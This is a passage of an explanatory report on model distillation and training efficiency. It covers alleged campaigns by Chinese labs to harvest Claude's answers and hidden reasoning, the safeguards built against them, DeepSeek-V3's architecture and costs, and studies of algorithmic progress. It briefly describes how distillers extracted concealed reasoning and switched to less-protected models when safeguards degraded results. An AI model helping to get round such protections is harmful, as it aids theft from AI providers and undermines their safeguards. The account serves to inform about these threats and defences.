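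Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers as well as to produce answers to copy. Those grades can serve as the scores for a company's own RL. Distillation and RL therefore overlap in practice, since a strong model can write the examples, set the tasks or grade the results.

Anthropic made much larger claims in September 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

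| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These five campaigns total about 190 million exchanges, some of which were also counted in an earlier accusation against Alibaba. That accusation, described in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic also alleged that several of the companies had extracted reasoning that Claude normally hides from users. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment, according to Exame (2026).

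The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much training data the companies obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed the replies off as their own, and Moonshot saved at least some of the replies for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. However, s1 needed only 1,000 examples, and Anthropic's research found that distillation could greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected.

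Anthropic competes with every company it accused, and its counts come from its own records. It supports limits on chip exports to China and, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal "to secure our lead". This doesn't make the accusations false, but outsiders can't easily check the numbers.

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI supported the accusations in a joint alert, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also allege that DeepSeek used American models to train both R1 and V3. According to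 Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies argue that V3's reported cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That figure covers only the chip-hours of V3's own training, so it would leave out the cost of data from any source.

DeepSeek had already told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The paper does acknowledge an indirect route. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose.

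DeepSeek's run on Qwen2-Math-7B supports the claim that RL works without a teacher. DeepSeek chose that model because it came out before o1 and so could not have been trained on a reasoning model's traces, and RL still raised its AIME score considerably. This makes it plausible that R1's reasoning came from RL, but it doesn't show what else went into DeepSeek's training data.

When US officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called it a standard method of AI development, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. An August article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's official theory magazine, rejected the charge that distillation is theft and presented it as a way to keep AI development open, according to AI Under Heaven.

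The two governments disagree about fraud, breach of contract and whether a model's answers count as its owner's property, but not about whether distillation is legitimate in general. The US agencies and Anthropic both say it is, and American companies have used it on each other. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

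It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Defences

The oldest defence is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI did this with o1 in 2024, and Claude now shows users a summary instead of its full reasoning. Reasoning traces are the most valuable data for a distiller, as Anthropic explains in a post summarised in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But users still see the final answers, and a student model can learn from those too.

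The other main defence is to detect the accounts used for distillation. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of use, tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation, and blocks requests its software flags as extraction attempts. It can also demand proof of identity. The US agencies recommend similar checks and suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers, or sending their requests to a weaker model, without telling them.

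On 12 October 2026 Anthropic claimed that its newest measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. It put the false-positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic has also said that the measures may not stay effective, and it expects to give up perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. The claimed reduction covers only the extraction Anthropic detects, so it would be overstated if distillers learned to avoid detection.

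Protecting one model can also push copiers towards another, and it cannot recover data that companies have already collected. Anthropic reported that Z.ai had tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, its strongest publicly available model, but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. Z.ai's staff then moved to an older Claude model and to a rival American laboratory's model, which they judged less well protected. According to Engadget, the US agencies allege that Moonshot obtained significant data from Fable for its Kimi K3 model despite the safeguards.

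### What a copier still needs

A distiller first needs access to the teacher's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Distillers have to wait for other models to be released. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

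A lab copying this way also needs a capable student model. s1 depended on a Qwen model that already did well in mathematics, and DeepSeek's distilled models improved with size.

Finally, training on a large collection of answers takes compute. The $3,000 estimate above was for 800,000 examples and a fairly small student. If all 151 million of Alibaba's alleged exchanges were as long as R1's contest answers, they would contain about 1.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so training a similar model on every exchange once would take roughly a tenth of V3's pretraining compute. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how long the exchanges were or how many it used. Still, distillation at this scale would take far more compute than a small team with a few chips has. Anthropic similarly argues that limits on chip exports also limit distillation.

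### Closing the gap or overtaking

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, has said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the frontier and would make it difficult to surpass the leaders, according to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost. LatePost reported this as the reason he told ByteDance's AI division in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models. The Information instead attributed the ban to fear of the White House, according to AI Under Heaven. ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, having distilled from OpenAI's products before that.

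None of the four students above outscored its teacher, which gives his argument some support. A distiller also has to wait for each new model from the company it copies, and gets little practice in building the systems that produced the teacher. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned in 2024 that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

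After distillation, a copier can run its own RL, which rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. Distilling first helps because most RL training is wasted on a weak starting model, as DeepSeek's first experiments showed, and distillation can quickly make such a model stronger. DeepSeek didn't run RL on its distilled models but expected that it would improve them substantially. A company might also learn from several teachers and combine their strengths.

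This second stage needs the heavy compute that distillation avoided. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that going further may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale RL. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half their compute for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A copier that wants to overtake them would also need a lot of compute, although distillation would give it a better model to start from.

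Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it had given up distillation. ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it earns money from other businesses. Some of its Chinese competitors can't, so they have a much stronger reason to keep distilling even if they agree with him.

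## How DeepSeek-V3 cut the cost of pretraining

R1 and the distilled models all started from base models that someone had already paid to pretrain. With V3, the model behind R1, DeepSeek made pretraining itself cheaper. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. This took 2.79 million chip-hours, including ordinary post-training. In his blog post *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, the programmer Simon Willison compared this with the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024. Meta trained on about the same amount of text. The main reason for the gap is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token.

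### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

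V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers. Each of these layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, and a token passes through it in three steps:

1. A small component called the router gives each of the 256 experts a score for this token.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and so does the shared expert.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to routed experts with higher scores.

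Epoch AI used the published settings to check the size of the model. One expert has 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 weights, or about 44 million, so the routed experts together hold

58 layers × 256 experts × 44 million ≈ 653 billion weights

A token uses nine experts per layer, about 23 billion weights in total. The other 14 billion or so active weights are in attention and other parts that every token uses. The router and the experts learn together how to divide the work, without the developers assigning them subjects such as law or chemistry.

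If the router sent most tokens to a few experts, the rest would learn little and the chips holding them would sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty interferes with training the model to predict text. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusts each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

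Mixture of experts was already public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, cites a 2017 paper on the technique and explains that Meta chose a dense design to keep training as stable as possible. Meta knew about the technique and had far more chips than DeepSeek, but decided the saving wasn't worth the risk.

### Latent attention and 8-bit arithmetic

V3's other well-known techniques save memory, network traffic and arithmetic. When a model generates text, its attention layers use information from every earlier token, so the model caches two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. Llama 3.1 405B shrinks this cache by letting groups of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, share keys and values. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short compressed vector per token instead of the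 keys and values.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, reports that V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. At 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. In exchange, V3 does more arithmetic when it writes long answers. Latent attention also produced better models than the alternatives in DeepSeek's tests, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results. Latent attention saves memory when the model runs, including when it writes answers during reinforcement learning (RL), so it explains little of the low pretraining cost.

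DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic in pretraining V3, while developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and half the network traffic. NVIDIA also lists the H100, from which the H800 derives, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit ones. But shorter numbers are less precise, and the errors can build up over a long run. To limit this, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks, each with its own scaling factor, and kept running totals in higher precision. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

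V3 also learned to predict the token after next. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are accepted, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### Why the saving isn't simply a factor of 11

Dividing 30.84 million chip-hours by 2.79 million gives about 11. This is a ratio of chip time, and the two runs used slightly different chips, but counting FLOP gives a similar result:

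| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The per-token figures are from Zhao and colleagues, and the Llama token count is from *Llama 3.1*, the engineer Glenn Lockwood's notes on the model. The compute ratio is about 10. It would count as a compute-equivalent gain only if the two methods reached the same result and differed only in the improvement being measured.

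V3 predicted text nearly as well as Llama 3.1 405B. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, its prediction error on the Pile, a standard collection of text, was 0.548, against 0.542 for Llama (lower is better). Comparisons between the finished chat models are less useful for judging pretraining because DeepSeek distilled reasoning from an early version of R1 into V3 during post-training.

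The training data also differed, and DeepSeek's text may have been better. Epoch AI said it would not be surprised if it was. Better text lets a model reach the same quality with less compute, whether or not the model uses mixture of experts.

The estimated gain in compute efficiency also depends on the baseline. Meta deliberately chose a conservative design for Llama 3, so a comparison with an earlier mixture-of-experts model would probably show a smaller gain. Llama 3 70B used about twice V3's compute and was weaker than V3, so DeepSeek's methods as a whole gave a more than twofold gain over it. The gain could plausibly be as high as tenfold, but these comparisons don't show how much came from architecture, data or number format.

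### The traffic between experts

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but creates a lot of network traffic. V3's experts don't fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64. At each layer, a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results must travel back.

Epoch AI estimated the traffic for the outward trip alone. A token's data at each layer consists of 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each, and a copy goes to each of the eight experts:

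2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 experts × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10^20 bytes

If all of it crossed the links between machines, at 50 gigabytes per second for each of the 2,048 chips, it would take

10^20 ÷ (2,048 × 50 billion) ≈ 980,000 seconds, or a little over 11 days

That covers only one step of the calculation. Bringing the results back multiplies the time by perhaps two or three. Training also has a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights and doubles the traffic. With a factor of three for the return trip, the total is 68 days, longer than the roughly 55 days DeepSeek's entire pretraining run took.

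DeepSeek reduced the time lost to communication between machines. It sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic. It also split the work into two small batches, so that a chip could calculate on one while the network carried data for the other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that communication would otherwise take about as long as calculation, so overlapping the two perfectly could halve the total time.

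The third measure was to send each token to fewer machines. An H800 machine contains eight chips, joined by links about four times as fast as those between machines. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups of 32 and put each group on one machine. For every token, V3 picks the four machines whose experts score best, then chooses eight experts only from those machines. Each machine receives one copy of the token and passes it on internally, so the token crosses the slow links at most four times instead of as many as eight. Together with the 8-bit numbers, this cuts Epoch AI's 11 days to under three.

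The rule restricts which experts a token can use, so it might have made the model slightly worse. DeepSeek tested its effect on accuracy before adopting it.

Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek-V3's training run used its chips at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek later reported 39% to 44%, mostly because they measured against a different peak. Epoch AI used the chip's 8-bit peak and assumed a slower version of the H800, while DeepSeek used the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. DeepSeek gave a range because the figure depends on whether one counts attention calculations that the model doesn't need. Measured against the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's figures come to between 19% and 22%.

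Several things slowed the chips. Up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication instead of arithmetic. In each training step of about 20 seconds, chips spent about two seconds waiting for one another. Some calculations still used 16-bit numbers, and rescaling the 8-bit blocks required moving data between different parts of the chip.

Judging by its chip-hours, Meta's run reached about 35% of its chips' peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did only slightly more useful arithmetic per chip-hour than Meta, despite using lower-precision numbers. Nearly all of DeepSeek's advantage came from needing less arithmetic per token. Its engineers' work mainly kept communication between chips from cancelling that advantage.

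### What publication handed over

DeepSeek published V3's weights, a detailed description of its architecture and number formats, and some of the software, including DeepGEMM for 8-bit matrix multiplication and DeepEP for communication between experts. Zhao and colleagues also described a number format they had designed and then dropped. It was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit formats, but converting numbers into and out of it could add 50% to 100% to communication time. Other developers can now avoid spending time on the same idea, at least on similar chips.

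Willison noted that DeepSeek described its 14.8 trillion training tokens as high-quality and diverse but didn't otherwise document them. A rival that copied the architecture would still have to build its own dataset and might get a worse model.

A copier would also need to build or rent a cluster with fast enough links. Zhao and colleagues estimate that building the network costs about $4,390 per chip. At that rate, a network for 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, excluding the chips themselves, which is more than the $5.6 million in rent that DeepSeek quoted for training V3. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of what the researchers call policy and regulatory constraints.

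Even with published code, a team needs engineers who can tune such a system. DeepSeek's researchers attribute their 8-bit training to close cooperation between the infrastructure and algorithm teams and to extensive experiments. Many of their choices also suit one chip, the H800. The limit of four machines per token makes sense because the H800's internal links are four times as fast as its external ones, and a team with different chips would have to find its own limit. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes adapting V3 and R1 to Huawei's hardware, though for running the models rather than training them.

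DeepSeek could also draw on earlier experiments. It had already used mixture of experts and latent attention in V2, released in May 2024. Its researchers tested each new technique on small models, made a few adjustments at large scale and then committed to a single full run. A lab that copies these techniques can skip many of the tests only if it uses the same data, model size and chips.

### What later models adopted

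Open-weight developers adopted parts of V3 within months. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes comparisons of model architectures, V3 became widely known and adopted only after R1 came out in January 2025. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) lists two papers, written by February, on bringing latent attention to other models.

The closest early copy was Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025. It used latent attention and mixture of experts, with about a trillion weights in total and 32 billion active per token. Moonshot evidently followed V3's design in about seven months and made the model larger.

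Mixture of experts spread more widely than latent attention, but V3 was not the only reason. Mistral had already released an open mixture-of-experts model in 2023. Meta switched to mixture of experts, but not latent attention, for Llama 4 in April 2025. That was only four months after V3's release, and Meta had probably started work on the model before V3 came out.

Developers still release dense models. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes Google's Gemma 4 family of April 2026, which includes a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights, intended for efficient use, and a dense one with 31 billion, intended for the best quality. At that size, the extra compute a dense model needs may be acceptable. DeepSeek kept mixture of experts for V4 but changed how the router calculates its scores, according to the online primer *DeepSeek V4*.

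The spread of 8-bit training is harder to trace because a model's published files show its architecture but not necessarily which number format the developer used in training.

### What it cost to find the ideas

DeepSeek itself developed only five of the 17 pretraining innovations that Peter Barnett (2025) found in V3. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he identified 36 such innovations behind Llama 3 and V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow such discoveries.

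For each innovation, he went back to the original paper and added up the compute used to train every model in it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need little total compute but many chips at once. These are some of his estimates:

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of today's language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
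| ZeRO, which spreads a model's weights and the numbers used to update them across the memory of many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| FP8-LM, a method for 8-bit training | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 15,824 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | not available |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | not available |

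The Transformer's inventors used less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100, a modern chip that provides about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed negligible total compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors only had to run them briefly to measure their speed.

Among the other innovations, the compute used rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Chip speed rose by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more on experiments as well as getting cheaper chips.

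Barnett found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US chip export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

By his estimates, the experiments behind the five DeepSeek innovations took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. At the speed V3's chips achieved in training, that is about 390,000 chip-hours, or $0.8 million at $2 an hour. His estimates for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute used in V3's pretraining run. A rival could therefore save some money by reading the papers, but would still have to pay for pretraining.

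These figures probably understate the compute used to discover these methods. Barnett counted only experiments that appeared in the final papers, which leaves out failed attempts and early trials. He also left out the earlier research each paper built on and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at large scale. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, most research compute went to work other than training released models, which suggests the omissions are large.

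The catalogue also leaves out post-training and closed models, though closed laboratories run the largest experiments. It has no chip-speed figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including all five from DeepSeek, so the result for eight H100s provides little evidence about those 13. Barnett's institute calls the paper "initial work".

But the estimate may exaggerate the effect of a cap. Researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also thinks they might turn to ideas that take less compute to develop.

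The average also doesn't show which innovations a cap would block. Seven of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips used more hardware than eight H100s provide. A lab capped at eight H100s could still invent a better tokenizer, but it would struggle to develop and test software for a cluster like DeepSeek's. A cap that lets a lab discover a method may also be far too tight for using it, since V3's final run took more than 20 times as much compute as the published experiments on latent attention.

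Barnett calculated that if the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute would need about 10^24 FLOP, and the median chip speed would equal that of about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what laboratories used to train frontier models in 2025.

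## Transformers and other improvements whose gains grow with compute

Most of the techniques behind DeepSeek-V3 were public before DeepSeek used them, so other labs could have adopted them too. But a technique whose gains grow with compute helps a lab with many chips more than one with few, even if both understand it perfectly. The transformer seems to be such a technique.

### How two methods drift apart

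Researchers judge pretraining by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As compute rises, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and E is the error that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. If two methods have the same α, the worse one needs the same multiple of the better one's compute at any scale to reach the same loss. If the better method has a larger α, that multiple grows with scale.

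*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured these curves for transformers and for LSTMs, the recurrent networks widely used for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The MIT team trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They used the same web text for all the models and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

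With E set at 1.9, the fitted curves were:

| Design | α | A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

By these fits, ten times more compute removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable error and 19% of a modern transformer's. Because the loss falls so slowly, an LSTM needs a great deal of extra compute to make up this seemingly small difference. The LSTM compute needed to match a transformer trained with compute C grows as C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. If one laboratory has ten times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to transformers, the larger one gets a lead that would have taken 24 times the compute with LSTMs. Both laboratories improve, but the one with less compute improves less.

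The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM therefore depends on where one measures it:

| Point of comparison | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, the easier target | 7.9 |
| A harder target within the experiments | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (extrapolated) | 352 |

The 7.9 figure is for a modern transformer against the LSTM, while the 352 figure covers only the switch to the 2017-style transformer. The largest runs also use far more compute than the typical 2023 figure. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3,000 times as much, so the same curves would give the transformer a much larger advantage at that scale.

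### Small changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues also tested changes made to the transformer since 2017. They started from a model with 3.6 million weights and reversed one change at a time. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, gave a gain of 1.44. Moving normalisation, a rescaling step, earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87, and a newer formula inside the feed-forward networks gave 1.17. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training made less than a 5% difference.

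The gains from the individual changes multiply to 3.55, but when the team reversed four of the changes at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one (2.7 times if individual training runs are compared instead of fitted curves). The team attributes this to the parts suiting one another, so that putting one old part into a modern model does more damage than going back to the old design entirely. Combining the gains reported in separate papers would therefore overstate progress.

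The old-style and modern transformers also had nearly the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093, so these changes help large and small models by about the same factor. A small laboratory can copy them and get the full benefit, but the benefit is modest. All the changes the team tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times at the easier target. Multiplying this by estimates from other papers for mixture of experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a total of about 76 times.

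### Splitting compute between model size and data

Another advance with a growing gain involves no new design at all. The compute for a transformer's pretraining is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at similar rates. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

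Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they lead to very different models:

| Rule | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion |

The team then used DeepMind's formula for the loss to calculate how much compute the better split saves. The gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. It grows because, under the Kaplan rule, a bigger compute budget goes mostly into weights that have too little text to learn from.

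After DeepMind published its rule, anyone with enough text could adopt it by changing two settings. A university group training at 10^20 FLOP would gain almost nothing, while a company training at 10^24 would get the equivalent of 18 times its compute. These estimates come from formulas, not new training runs, and assume that DeepMind's formula is correct.

### Adding up ten years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. Ho's team looked at hundreds of published language models and concluded that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that this still mattered less than the growth in compute.

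The MIT team's account of the same period, measured at 2023 compute, is:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at all scales | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because gains multiply, each change's share is measured on the logarithm of the total, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain. The two compute-dependent changes account for 88%, compared with 91% in an earlier version of the paper, which measured them at the higher compute typical of 2025. The total has changed more than the share, and the paper's abstract still gives 6,930. The team thinks the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000 could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in its exponents.

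### Sorting techniques by whether they need scale

Sanderson and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances, classified seven techniques by reading the original papers. They then tested five of them on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights, using 50,000 steps per training run.

| Technique | Class | Gain estimated from papers | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
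|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
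| The three independent techniques together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shrinks the cache by sharing one set of keys and values among all the attention heads. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside each layer to keep training stable.

The team concluded that progress could continue without more compute, since three techniques that need little compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. But at the larger model size the gain was only 1.8, and the gains from rotary encoding and layer normalisation both shrank, so the tests don't clearly support calling the techniques compute-independent. The tests also cover only a doubling in size, and the team stopped the runs at 50,000 steps to save money, although a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000.

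Sparse attention's compute-dependent label rests mostly on the argument that the technique matters most for very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process. The estimated gain of 4.8 multiplies one model's advantage in size by its advantage in time per step, which probably counts the same saving twice, since smaller models already take less time per step. The test results also conflict with the team's own definition, under which a technique that reaches a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 against the baseline's 3.54, yet its published gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem by a smaller margin.

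Mixture of experts is the most important of the doubtful cases, because V3 and many later models use it. Sanderson and colleagues considered it too complex to build at the model sizes their budget allowed. They give two estimates of its gain, 11 and 7. The first is based on Llama 3.1 405B using 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, a gap that also reflects other differences between the models. The second comes from a speed comparison in an earlier paper. They acknowledge that the technique already helped much smaller models in 2017.

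Other researchers have better evidence that the gain grows with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies of mixture of experts. One found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20, so they disagree about its size, but in both the gain rose with compute. A comment under *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT group's post about its paper, gives one reason why estimates vary. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text per active weight than a dense one, so a test that gives both the same amount will understate its advantage. The commenter estimated that with the right amount, the gain is 3 when an eighth of the weights are active and 6 when a thirty-second are.

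Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture of experts a fixed gain of 2 and classified it as a change that helps equally at all scales. If Forethought is right, compute-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the gains Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

The MIT team measured its LSTMs at under 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the curve to 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times as much compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho wrote that an earlier version "involves heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Hans Gundlach, the MIT study's lead author, told Ho that the project had little compute to work with.

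Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such a distance. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The team reports that the two compute-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking is much more certain than the figure of 3,360.

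Transformer exponents also differ between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, and a 2024 study by Tomer Porian and colleagues found between 0.092 and 0.106. This spread is larger than the difference between transformers and LSTMs in the MIT experiments. Much of it probably comes from different text and tokenizers, which is why the MIT team trained both designs on the same data.

The comparison also depends on a single kind of LSTM with one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size, which is somewhat reassuring. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while many have spent years learning to scale transformers, and the team accepts that better tuning might narrow the gap. The LSTMs also trained on stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, against 128 for the transformers, which may have held them back. The comparison shows how well LSTMs scale with current methods,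 and better methods could reduce the 352.

All these gains are measured in pretraining loss, which is the most serious limitation for judging rivals. A lower loss doesn't translate at a fixed rate into the abilities users care about, such as writing working code or answering questions. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning (RL) and other post-training, where the cheapest copies have appeared.

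### The dispute over the 22,000

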